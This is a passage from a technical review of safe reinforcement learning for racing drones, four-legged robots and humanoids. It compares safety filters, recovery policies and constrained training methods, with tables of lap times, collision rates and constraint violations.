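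A safety filter might not have prevented those two crashes. A filter uses the estimated state to check whether an action is safe, and here the estimate was wrong. Unless the filter allowed for errors that large, it could have let the drone fly straight into a gate. The simulator also left out such errors, so it predicted lap times accurately but crash rates poorly. Some newer policies, such as *SkyDreamer* (2025), go directly from processed camera images to motor commands, but a filter on such a drone would still need a reliable estimate of its position.

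Reliability decided the next championship, held in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. TII Racing, a team from a local research institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of Delft's 12.832, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). But its drone lost the final against a human, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim, 5–4. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to make a mistake. In the deciding heat, the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

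Caution also helped one team in the AI Grand Prix, a contest run by the American defence company Anduril in which every team flies the same type of drone. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a semi-final in which 15 teams competed for ten places in the final. A Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone, which found one gate at a time and flew through it carefully, came ninth and qualified.

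### What a lap time leaves out

Racing gives a useful estimate of how fast a quadrotor can fly near its physical limits, but it doesn't show how much a safety guarantee would reduce that speed.

One reason is that racing policies are already trained to avoid crashes. A drone that hits a gate usually loses the run, and Bahnam and colleagues also included a crash penalty in the reward. In this report's terms, a racing policy is therefore a penalty-trained baseline. How much a crash matters depends on the rules of the race. In the 2025 time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted. If M17's success rate of five in seven held for every flight, it would finish at least one of three attempts about 98% of the time. A team that had to finish three knockout heats in a row would do so 36% of the time with M17 and 69% with M23.

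The speed gap between the fast and slow networks also doesn't measure how much speed a drone would lose if its safety were guaranteed. M23 took about 40% longer than the fastest network and still failed in five of its 43 flights. Flying slower made the drone more reliable, but still far from reliable enough for a hard constraint.

### Speed inside a tunnel

A fairer test would fly the same drone on the same track with and without a constraint. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It builds the constraint into a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the next 0.8 seconds of flight, rather than adding a filter to a learned policy. The drone has to stay inside an imaginary tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrows to fit through them. Each plan must also end on a loop that the drone can fly forever, so that it always has a safe way to continue.

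The team raced this controller on a seven-gate track against an earlier version without the tunnel and against a leading reinforcement learning policy.

| Controller on the real drone | Average lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive, no tunnel | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Predictive, with tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| Predictive, with tunnel and a model improved from flight data | 5.38 s | 100% |
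| Learned policy, no tunnel | 5.35 s | 85% |

The best constrained controller was 0.03 seconds slower than the learned policy, a gap much smaller than the variation between laps. The tunnel also made the predictive controller faster, because the drone could cut corners as long as it stayed inside. Without the tunnel, the controller had to follow a reference path closely to avoid hitting the gates.

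This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the constraint caused no loss of performance. The learned policy's reward penalised it for passing far from the centre of a gate, so it also gave up some speed for safety. The tunnel was a soft constraint in practice, because the solver could not always satisfy a hard one in real time. Ten test episodes without a crash are too few to establish a very low crash rate, because a controller that crashed in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten. The drone was also tracked to within millimetres by 36 cameras, which removed the kind of error that had brought down M17.

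Later work achieved faster laps while keeping the constraints. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) uses data from previous laps to improve the next one. On a real drone, this method improved lap time by 6.05% over the most aggressive version of MPCC++.

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, did put a filter on a racing drone, but with a human pilot. The filter kept the drone inside an invisible fence. It repeatedly simulated an emergency stop, found the smallest safety margin h along the way, and mixed the pilot's command with the stopping command:

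a = λ · a_pilot + (1 − λ) · a_stop, with λ = 1 − exp(−βh/v),

where v is the speed toward the fence and β sets how late the filter takes over. Far from the fence λ is close to 1, and the pilot has full control.

In one test the pilot flew at the fence at 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m away and stopped 1.7 m short, which required an average deceleration of about 3.2 g. At 104 km/h, it would have covered the unused 1.7 m in only 0.06 seconds. The filter could slow a drone more on a race track, because it also restricts movement parallel to a boundary, and fast lines pass close to the gates. Singletary and colleagues noted this weakness but did not measure lap times.

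How much a filter reduces performance depends strongly on how fast the drone flies and how hard it can brake. In simulations, *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) found that a barrier-function filter had to intervene more often and more forcefully as speed rose. When too little acceleration was available, no command could satisfy the constraints. For example, a drone held to the 0.25-radian tilt limit of the Crazyflie flights can brake at about 2.5 m/s² in level flight, so it needs 20 cm to stop from 1 m/s but 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. The small losses that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured at low speed may therefore not carry over to a racing drone.

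## Four-legged robots: switching to a recovery policy

A running four-legged robot can hit an obstacle or fall over, and freezing prevents neither. A common defence is to train two controllers. A fast *task policy* controls the robot until an estimate of danger gets too high, and then a *recovery policy* takes over. In simulation, one such design cut a robot's collision rate from 21.7% to 5.7% but made its successful runs 13% slower. With another, a real robot practised two new gaits for 74 minutes without falling. The loss of performance depends heavily on when the recovery policy takes over and when it returns control.

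### Two policies and a switch

The current form of this design comes from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had also paired a learner with a safety controller, but they usually needed a model of the robot or an exact description of the constraints. *Recovery RL* learns the recovery policy from data, together with a *safety critic*. This network estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, and the recovery policy acts whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. Both networks are first trained on recorded examples of violations, so the robot doesn't have to discover every danger itself. The method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method on a surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images.

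A recovery policy may stay in control for many steps because a stumbling robot needs time to regain its balance, whereas many safety filters correct one action at a time.

### Agile But Safe

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, used two policies to make a Unitree Go1 run quickly through cluttered spaces. They trained the task policy, which they call the agile policy, with PPO in simulation. They rewarded it for running fast and reaching a goal a few metres away, and penalized it heavily for each collision.

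The estimate of danger is a *reach-avoid value*, which combines two functions of the state. The function ζ(s) is positive during a collision and negative otherwise. The function l(s) is positive while the robot is more than 50 cm from the goal, and zero or negative once it is closer. The value satisfies

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where s′ is the next state under the agile policy. The inner minimum picks the better of being at the goal now and getting there later, and the outer maximum lets a collision on the way override it. V is therefore zero or negative exactly when the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision.

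For example, l is 0.6 at 1 m from the goal and −0.6 at 25 cm, and ζ is −1 when nothing is touching the robot. If the agile policy is about to stop safely 25 cm from the goal, the value at 1 m is max{−1, min{0.6, −0.6}} = −0.6. If it is about to hit a pillar, where the value is 1, the value at 1 m is max{−1, min{0.6, 1}} = 0.6.

To train a network V̂ to estimate this value, He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. They adjusted the network to bring V̂(s) closer to the target

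γ max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V̂(s′) } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), ζ(s) },

with V̂(s′) taken from the previous round of training. The discount γ = 0.999999 makes the underlying equation suitable for repeated updates and hardly changes its solution. The network's inputs are the body's velocity and rotation, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays. It ignores the joint angles, which would make the problem much larger.

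The reach-avoid value predicts only what the agile policy will do, whereas the learned safety value described earlier assumes that the robot will do its best to stay safe. The reach-avoid value is easier to learn, because training needs no search over alternative actions, but you can't tell from a high value whether the recovery policy can still save the robot. The value is also positive when the agile policy would stay safe but never reach the goal.

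The agile policy has control while V̂ is below −0.05. Otherwise the computer searches for a velocity command, consisting of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate:

minimise the distance to the goal 0.05 s from now, subject to V̂(command, goal, distances) < −0.05.

The robot feeds candidate velocities into the network in place of its real one and picks a safe one that makes the most progress. The search starts from the current velocity and takes at most five steps. The recovery policy then moves the legs to follow the chosen velocity until the network's value for the robot's real velocity drops below the threshold.

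The search's weak point is that it assumes the robot can adopt the new velocity almost at once. If the robot is running at 3 m/s, the only safe command is 1 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s², it will take 0.4 seconds to slow down and travel 0.8 m in that time. The constraint on V̂ does not account for this delay or distance.

### Fewer collisions, but more timeouts

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, a harder course than most training courses. They compared it with the agile policy alone and with a Lagrangian version of PPO. They trained each cautious version with half the usual reward for speed. The table shows averages over three training seeds, with 10,000 test runs each, and its speeds include only successful runs.

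| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy alone, cautious | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Agile and recovery policies | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile and recovery policies, cautious | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| Lagrangian PPO | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
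| Lagrangian PPO, cautious | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 m/s |

The best evidence for switching comes from comparing controllers that ran at about the same speed. The cautious agile policy averaged 2.04 m/s and collided in 15.5% of its runs, while the standard two-policy system averaged 2.08 m/s and collided in 5.7%. Slowing down where the network predicted trouble therefore prevented collisions much more effectively than slowing down everywhere.

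However, the recovery policy barely raised the success rate. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points but timeouts rose by 14, so most of the runs that would have crashed seem to have ended with the robot stuck among the obstacles instead. The 13% drop in speed excludes those runs, so it understates the loss in performance. For a robot that can try again or call for help, a timeout is still far better than a crash.

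Lagrangian PPO was slower and less safe than the two-policy system, so some of its performance loss must have been avoidable. The size of the unavoidable loss is unknown because the agile policy was also trained with a collision penalty.

On the real Go1, the system used a depth camera to estimate the distances to obstacles. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The agile policy alone was faster but collided more often, and Lagrangian PPO was slower and less safe than the two-policy system. The robot's top speed was 3.1 m/s, and it averaged 1.5 m/s in a demonstration in the corridor. It collided once in the ten test runs there, because the vision network missed an object in the poor light and the value network therefore had no data on it.

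### Learning new gaits on a real robot

He and colleagues trained entirely in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google used a recovery policy to explore safely on hardware, where the main danger was falling. They trained a 12.7 kg Unitree A1 on three tasks: walking with less energy, walking with its feet close together like a model on a catwalk, and balancing on two diagonally opposite legs.

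A *safety trigger set*, a list of warning signs, replaced the learned estimate of danger. The recovery policy took over if the A1's body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, tilted more than 0.26 radians (about 15 degrees), moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolled faster than 0.5 radians per second. The learner lost one unit of reward for every step under the recovery policy, which encouraged it to avoid triggering a takeover.

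The method uses a simplified model of the robot to predict which states the learner would reach next, and it returns control to the learner only if all of those states lie outside the trigger set. This prevents the two policies from swapping control every few steps. The A1's computer was too slow for these predictions, so on hardware the recovery policy kept control for one second each time.

| Task | Practice time | Falls | Result | Steps under recovery |
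|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot | From 20% to nearly 0% |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal | 6.8% in the first round |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row | From 82.5% to 67.5% |

Yang (2022) reports the count of four falls in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a blog post about the work. The balancing policy was first trained in simulation. Before it practiced on the robot, it managed two jumps according to the paper, or one according to the post. The other two policies started from scratch.

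The learner only chose settings such as the stepping frequency and the position of the feet, and a conventional predictive controller turned these into motor torques, so the robot did not have to learn to walk. The recovery policy on the robot was also a predictive controller. The team had tuned it in simulation, and it worked better on the robot than a learned recovery policy. The result is good evidence that a robot can safely refine a working gait, but weaker evidence that it can safely learn to control its motors directly.

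The gains in the table are relative to a standard or simulator-trained gait, so they do not show how much the constraint reduced performance. Yang and colleagues did not train an unconstrained policy on the A1, because such a policy could not complete the ten runs needed for one update without falling. A simulated robot fell 48.6% less often on average with their method than with the baselines, and earned similar or higher rewards.

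### When switching is expensive

A switch can come too late, too early or at a bad moment in the robot's stride.

Late detection matters most at high speed, when the robot needs more room to stop. He and colleagues first trained the value network with labels that marked only the moment of a collision as a failure, and the network missed many collisions with the sides of obstacles. They then raised the label ζ gradually over the ten steps before each crash. This cut the collision rate from 14.7% to 5.7%, but average speed fell from 2.27 to 2.08 m/s and the success rate from 81.7% to 79.1%.

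False alarms can reduce performance even more. In simulated catwalk training, Yang and colleagues halved the sideways speed and roll rate that triggered the recovery policy. The number of falls dropped from 335 to 275, but it varied so widely between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The reward fell from 1,575 to 677. The recovery policy was now interrupting movements the learner needed to practise.

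Waiting longer before returning control to the learner worked better. Doubling the prediction time from 0.16 to 0.32 seconds reduced falls from 335 to 204 and lowered the reward only from 1,575 to 1,433. A robot that has just recovered may still be close to falling, so a little extra time under the recovery policy prevents many falls without limiting what the learner can try from a stable position.

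The danger estimate can also be too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues ran Recovery RL on the real catwalk task with a safety critic trained on a policy designed to cause as many violations as possible. In the first round, the recovery policy controlled the robot for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% under their own method. There were no falls with either method, so almost all of the extra interventions were unnecessary.

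Switching controllers can itself destabilize a robot. If a running robot locks its legs, its momentum can tip it over. The recovery policy in Agile But Safe therefore keeps the robot stepping while it brakes, and the robot may put its knees on the ground to stop faster. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, 9.5% of training runs ended in a fall when the robot was learning to pace, moving both legs on one side together, compared with 2.5% on the catwalk task. They attribute the higher rate to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble when that policy took over.

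A recovery policy can be trained on such moments. *SEVI* (2026), a method for learning on real robots, uses recordings of a human operator steering the robot back when it is close to failure.

### Learning from runs that two policies share

Recovery also complicates training. If the learner stumbles and the recovery policy steadies the robot, an algorithm such as PPO may treat the steadying actions as the learner's own and update it in the wrong direction. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided this by recording the action that the task policy had proposed. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, instead leave the recovery steps out of the policy update:

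∇J = E[ (sum of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over steps inside the safe region) × return ].

The return still covers the whole run, so it reflects any reward lost during a recovery that the learner's actions led to. A second term trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only where the recovery succeeded.

On a simulated Go1, SafeExplorer fell 21 times less often during training than ordinary PPO and earned at least as much reward. This count assumes a trained recovery policy is already available. On Ant, a simpler simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy was unreliable, and 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached its target reward in all ten training runs, while none of the five baselines reached it in any run.

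### Constraints during simulated training

When training takes place in a simulator, many researchers do without a recovery policy and train a single policy to respect the robot's limits. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, did this for six four-legged robots and one humanoid. They used three reward terms and 11 constraints, including limits on joint angles, motor torques, body contact and foot slip. The policy maximises

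J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))/t,

where Cₖ is the expected cost for constraint k and dₖ is its limit. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls steeply and pushes the policy back. The setting t controls how early this happens. With t = 10 the simulated robot kept well inside its limits but followed commands less closely, and with t = 1,000 it broke one of them. Kim and colleagues used t = 100 for every robot.

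These are expected-cost constraints. The limit on joint angles, for example, allows violations averaging 2.5% across joints and time steps. In 25 minutes of outdoor walking, a real robot called Raibo averaged 0.7%.

The constrained gait was not noticeably slower. Under the constrained policy, Raibo followed velocity commands less accurately than under a policy trained with 12 reward terms and no explicit constraints, with an average error of 0.498 against 0.359, but the two policies used different formulas to reward accuracy. When Kim and colleagues gave both the same formula, the constrained policy's error fell to 0.367, and the two reached similar top speeds. The reward-only policy was another penalty-trained baseline, because it was penalized for unsafe movements.

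The main benefit was easier tuning. To move from one robot to another, the team changed only one reward coefficient and some limits with obvious physical meanings, such as how high to lift the feet. The reward-only method tracked commands poorly when they moved it from Raibo to the heavier ANYmal C without retuning. In a worked example, correcting unwanted body contact, foot slip and the wrong gait took three rounds of training with constraints and nine with rewards alone. This is a single example that the team devised, so the saving on a real project could be quite different.

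Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method. Whenever the robot breaks a constraint in training, it loses a fraction δ of all its future reward:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, violationᵢ / largest recent violationᵢ).

If pᵢ is 0.25 and the violation is half as large as the worst recent one, δ is 0.125. A robot that violates the constraint by this much for ten steps retains only about 26% of its later reward. Because δ grows with the violation, the policy can also learn which direction leads back to safety.

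For collisions and hard footfalls, pᵢ was 1, and for the other constraints it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for every constraint from the start, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint and so it never received any reward. With the gentler schedule, the robot learned a policy that broke its torque limit only 0.5% of the time on flat ground in simulation.

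On Solo-12, a real four-legged robot, the method completed 79.4% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. A version that also expressed the walking task as a constraint completed 90.6%, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time instead of 0.5%. The difference in completion rate came mostly from stairs taken sideways, which the robot often did not attempt to climb under the first method.

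Poorly chosen constraints did much more harm. The team normally switched off its constraints on walking style on rough ground. When it left them on, success fell to 34.4%, because a robot that must keep its body level cannot easily climb onto a platform. The robot also exceeded its torque limit more often, so the extra constraints did not make it safer.

### Recent results on the Unitree Go2

Offline training removes the risk of new falls while the policy learns. *Divide and Conquer*, by Zhu, Ying and Wei, introduces SEVPO, which learns entirely from recorded data and trains one policy to handle both the task and recovery. It estimates future costs cautiously to identify safe states. In those states it maximises reward within the constraint, and elsewhere it looks for the least costly way back to safety. The team used it to train a Go2 for changing surroundings. Falls can still happen while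 the data are being collected, and the policy can only learn about situations that the data cover.

Caution can make a legged robot less capable. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares policies with different levels of caution on a real Go2. The most cautious policy took shorter steps and failed to climb a ramp in 30% of its attempts. A moderately cautious policy developed a steady trot and had the highest success rate, failing mostly when it drifted off the side of the ramp.

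## Humanoids: constraints built into training

A humanoid stands on two small feet, so braking hard to avoid an obstacle can cause a fall. This makes it difficult to design a filter that always has a safe command ready. Several teams therefore build the constraints into simulated training and run the finished policy on the robot without a filter. Their humanoids have walked around obstacles, climbed stairs and dodged balls, but a policy that behaves well in simulation may not do so on hardware. One policy learned in simulation to respect a Unitree H1's torque limits, but on the real robot it exceeded them about nine times a second until a filter corrected its commands.

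### Training with a filter, running without it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function h twice at each training step. The policy proposes a velocity v, and a filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier inequality:

v_safe = v if ∇h·v ≥ −αh, and otherwise v_safe = v − (∇h·v + αh)∇h/‖∇h‖².

Here ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and α is a constant. With a single constraint, this formula gives the answer directly, so the computer doesn't have to run an optimisation in each of 4,096 parallel simulations. The simulated robot executes v_safe, and the policy receives an extra reward:

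r = w[min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1].

The first term measures how much the proposal violated the inequality, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change the proposal. Both parts are zero for a safe proposal and negative otherwise.

Suppose a robot is heading straight for an obstacle 0.5 m away, and α is 1. The inequality lets it approach at up to 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s. The extra reward counters the action aliasing described earlier by giving that proposal a lower reward than a safe one. With the paper's settings for a navigation task (σ = 0.5, w = 100), the unsafe proposal loses about 60 units of reward, while a step toward the goal at full speed earns 20.

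In that task, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. Yang, Werner and colleagues trained it in four ways and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. They then repeated the experiment, adding random disturbances to the robot's velocity with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed.

| Training | Filter on during test | Success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
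| Filter and extra reward | Yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and extra reward | No | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Extra reward only | No | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% | 55.0% |

The policy trained with only the filter depended on it completely, and without it did worse than a policy that had never had a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw something similar with a quadrotor policy, whose return collapsed when they switched its filter off. Training with the extra reward as well prevented most of this dependence, but removing the filter still raised that policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

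The extra reward also accounts for most of the unfiltered policy's success. Without disturbances, adding the filter to training improved the result by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With disturbances, the gain was about 4 points, or three standard errors. The filter also sped up training and prevented collisions during it, though only simulated ones.

These results do not show how much the constraint slowed the robot, because the paper reports success rates but no travel times. The policy trained with neither component is also a weak baseline, because its penalty for collisions was only 1 unit, a twentieth of the reward it could earn from one step at full speed.

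### Obstacles and stairs on the Unitree G1

Yang, Werner and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The policies controlled its 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For the obstacle task, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. For stairs, h was the forward distance from the swinging foot to the next riser (the vertical face of a step), because the robot can trip if its toe hits the riser.

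The real G1 located obstacles with a depth camera and walked around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It climbed stairs without seeing them, adjusting its steps using only its internal sensors. It climbed steps 30 cm high, while a robot running a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its foot and stumbled. It also climbed several outdoor staircases with lower steps.

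On stairs, the constraint seems to have improved performance, since a foot that clears the riser is both safer and better at climbing. But the team also adapted the foot-lifting reward to the height of the next step and penalized force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement. The paper gives no success counts for the hardware tests, so they show what the robot can do but not how reliably.

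### What guarantee is left without the filter

Once the filter is off, nothing checks the robot's commands, so the barrier function no longer guarantees safety. *HULK* (2026), which applies the same approach to humanoids that move and handle objects forcefully, acknowledges that neither its approximate training filter nor its final policy, which runs unfiltered, has the guarantee that an ideal barrier function would provide.

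Even with the filter on, the guarantee in *CBF-RL* applies only to a point that can change its velocity instantly. The proof also shows that discrete time steps add only a small error if the steps are short. A walking humanoid cannot change its velocity instantly, and the wall example showed the danger of a barrier function that ignores braking distance.

That leaves a success rate measured in tests. *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) measured it for a G1 playing dodgeball. The balls were thrown from 2–3 m away and took about 0.6 seconds to arrive. A throw counted as a success if the ball did not touch the robot and the robot stayed upright. A motionless robot succeeded on only 4% of throws.

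They compared two kinds of barrier training. The *link barrier* adds a penalty based on the body part closest to breaking the barrier condition. The stricter *joint barrier* also calculates how the joints should have moved to avoid the ball, and penalises the policy for moving them differently. The joint barrier can also run as a filter during the test. The table gives simulated success rates when the robot walked back to its starting place between throws.

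| What the policy knows about the ball | No barrier | Link barrier | Joint barrier | Joint barrier with filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and speed | 96% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| View from a fixed head camera | 86% | 89% | 76% | 90% |
| View from a camera that tracks the ball | 92% | 94% | 90% | 95% |

The filter gave the best result in every row, but it needs the ball's exact position and speed, which the real robot's sensors could not supply. Without the filter, the stricter barrier reduced success with a fixed camera from 86% to 76%. Yang, Li and Ames suggest that the policy could not see the ball well enough to learn what the barrier required, and learned worse dodges. With a tracking camera, the same training reached 90%, which supports this explanation.

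Barrier training can also reduce performance when the robot has exact information. In a separate test where the simulator reset the robot before each throw, the policy with exact information succeeded on 98% of throws when trained without a barrier and 88% when trained with the link barrier. The policy without a barrier was in effect trained with a penalty, because a hit ended its training run.

On the real G1, the policy trained with the link barrier and a fixed camera dodged 19 of 20 throws. This is impressive for a robot reacting to a coarse depth image, but with only 20 throws, the result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 75%.

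### A safety filter for the training update

Robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning (*RSGF-RL*) applies a constraint to the training algorithm instead of the robot's actions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to humanoids. The policy network has weights θ and return J(θ). V(θ) measures constraint violation and is zero or negative when the policy is safe. For an expected-cost constraint, V is the expected cost minus its limit.

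Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction ∇J, which increases return fastest. RSGF-RL looks for the closest direction ξ that also satisfies a safety condition:

minimise ½‖ξ − ∇J‖² subject to αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

It then updates the weights to θ + ηξ, where η is the step size. The term ∇V·ξ is the rate at which the update would increase the violation. When V is well below zero, the update may raise it part of the way toward zero. At zero, the update must not raise V, and if the policy is already unsafe, the update must lower it. This applies the logic of a control barrier function to the policy's weights instead of the robot's state. The β term makes the constraint stricter for large steps, because the current slope of V predicts its value less accurately further away.

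Suppose a policy has two weights, where increasing the first raises both return and risk, and increasing the second raises only return. Let ∇J = (1, 1), ∇V = (1, 0) and α = β = 1. If V = −2, the direction (1, 1) just satisfies the condition, and the algorithm uses it unchanged. If V = 0, the closest permitted direction is about (−0.11, 0.45). Training still increases the second weight, though more slowly, and slightly decreases the first, which lowers risk.

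If the values of V and its slope are exact and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts safe stays safe after every update. In practice, the algorithm must estimate both from simulated runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that the violation then stays, with high probability, below a bound that depends on the number of runs and any systematic error in the estimates. They use PPO to propose each update, and RSGF-RL replaces the proposal only if it breaks the safety condition.

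### Walking, squatting, crawling and flying

Mestres and colleagues trained the G1 on three tasks, with five random seeds each. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 67 cm above the ground, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the support area of its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 40 cm high, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 20 cm.

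In simulation, RSGF-RL produced far fewer violations than plain PPO on the walking task and ended with a similar return. This suggests that meeting the constraints required little loss of performance, which is unsurprising because the reward already favoured an upright robot with its base at 79 cm, so good walking and safe walking largely coincided.

For squatting and crawling, the robot imitated recorded human movements. RSGF-RL learned both while respecting the height limits, and plain PPO did not. However, small changes in height affect the imitation reward only slightly. The robot still gets 97% of the position reward when its base is 5 cm from the target, so a constraint can visibly change a squat while barely affecting its return.

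The team compared more methods on squatting:

| Method compared with RSGF-RL | Safety | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Worse; broke the height limit | No constraint in training |
| CPO | Worse | Lower |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Worse | Very similar |
| PPO with a well-chosen penalty | Similar | Similar |

The result in the last row weakens the case for a special algorithm. On the quadrotor, too, a well-chosen penalty achieved most of the benefit of training with a filter. Mestres and colleagues reply that the right penalty depends heavily on the task and that nobody knows it in advance, so finding it takes extra training runs.

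Their drone experiment supports this reply. A simulated Crazyflie had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight at it. This time PPO had safety penalties for collisions, for coming within 10 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the arena, and for being on course to come that close within half a second. It still sacrificed safety for higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable return.

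RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, and Mestres and colleagues report that its settings needed little tuning on the drone. But one of them, α, was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, a 5,000-fold difference, so a new robot may still require some tuning.

The team ran the policies on a real G1 and a real Crazyflie without further training. The G1 respected its height limits while squatting and crawling, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. These were demonstrations, and the team did not report failure rates.

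### How far the proofs are from the experiments

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depart from their theory. They used fewer simulated runs and larger update steps than the proofs require, and they could not tightly bound the systematic errors in their estimates. In the crawling task, they also tightened the height limit during training, which their analysis does not fully cover.

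The theorem would require far more runs than the team used. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers and went through about 6,000 updates. If each component of the estimated slope lies between −1 and 1, and the designer wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence over the whole of training, the theorem would require about 800 million runs for every update. The team used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulators.

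The theorem also guarantees very little for a policy that starts out unsafe. With the humanoid settings, it guarantees only that the initial violation shrinks by about 6% over all of squat training, even before allowing for errors in the estimates. The actual improvement was much greater, so the theory does not explain most of it.

The experiments also used a weaker constraint than the one in the paper's title. Directly limiting the probability of failure tended to stall learning, so the team limited an expected cost instead. If future costs counted in full, the chosen limit would keep the chance of a violation below 10% per run. But the team discounted future costs by 1% per step, which raises the paper's bound on that chance to about 300% over a 500-step run, so the bound guarantees nothing. The low violation rates are therefore test results, like those from dodgeball, rather than guarantees.

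The promise of safety throughout training matters most when a robot learns on hardware, but these robots learned in simulation. Squatting took about 590 million simulated steps, which would be 137 days of continuous practice for a single G1. The falls that RSGF-RL prevented during training would not have damaged any hardware, so the useful result for these robots is a safer finished policy.

### Correcting commands on the real robot

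Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, take the opposite approach. They leave training alone and put a filter on the finished robot. At each control step, the filter solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared error to minimise and linear constraints. It searches for the joint accelerations that

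minimise ‖τ − τ_policy‖² subject to limits on position, speed, torque and self-collision,

where τ is the torque the accelerations require and τ_policy is the torque the policy asked for. A second version minimises the change in acceleration instead of torque.

The filter turns each limit into a limit on acceleration. For a joint at position q with speed v, the simplest form of the upper position limit is

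acceleration ≤ (λ²/4)(q_max − q) − λv.

With λ = 20, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its end stop and moving toward it at 0.5 radians per second may keep its speed but not increase it. At 1 radian per second, it has to brake at 10 radians per second squared.

The team tested the filter on a real H1 with a walking policy trained using CaT, the method from the previous section that takes away future reward after a violation. The table gives violations per second, summed over all joints.

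| Limit | Policy alone | Filter minimising torque change | Filter minimising acceleration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-collision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better version of the filter. Almost all of the reduction was in torque violations. Capping each torque at its limit might have prevented those too, but Muraccioli and colleagues did not try that on the real H1. The policy's training had not constrained joint speed, and violations of the joint speed limits fell only slightly with one version of the filter and rose with the other.

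Constraints imposed in training can also transfer poorly to the robot. In the first column, the policy trained with CaT to respect its torque limits exceeded them 3.14 times a second in simulation and almost three times as often on the robot.

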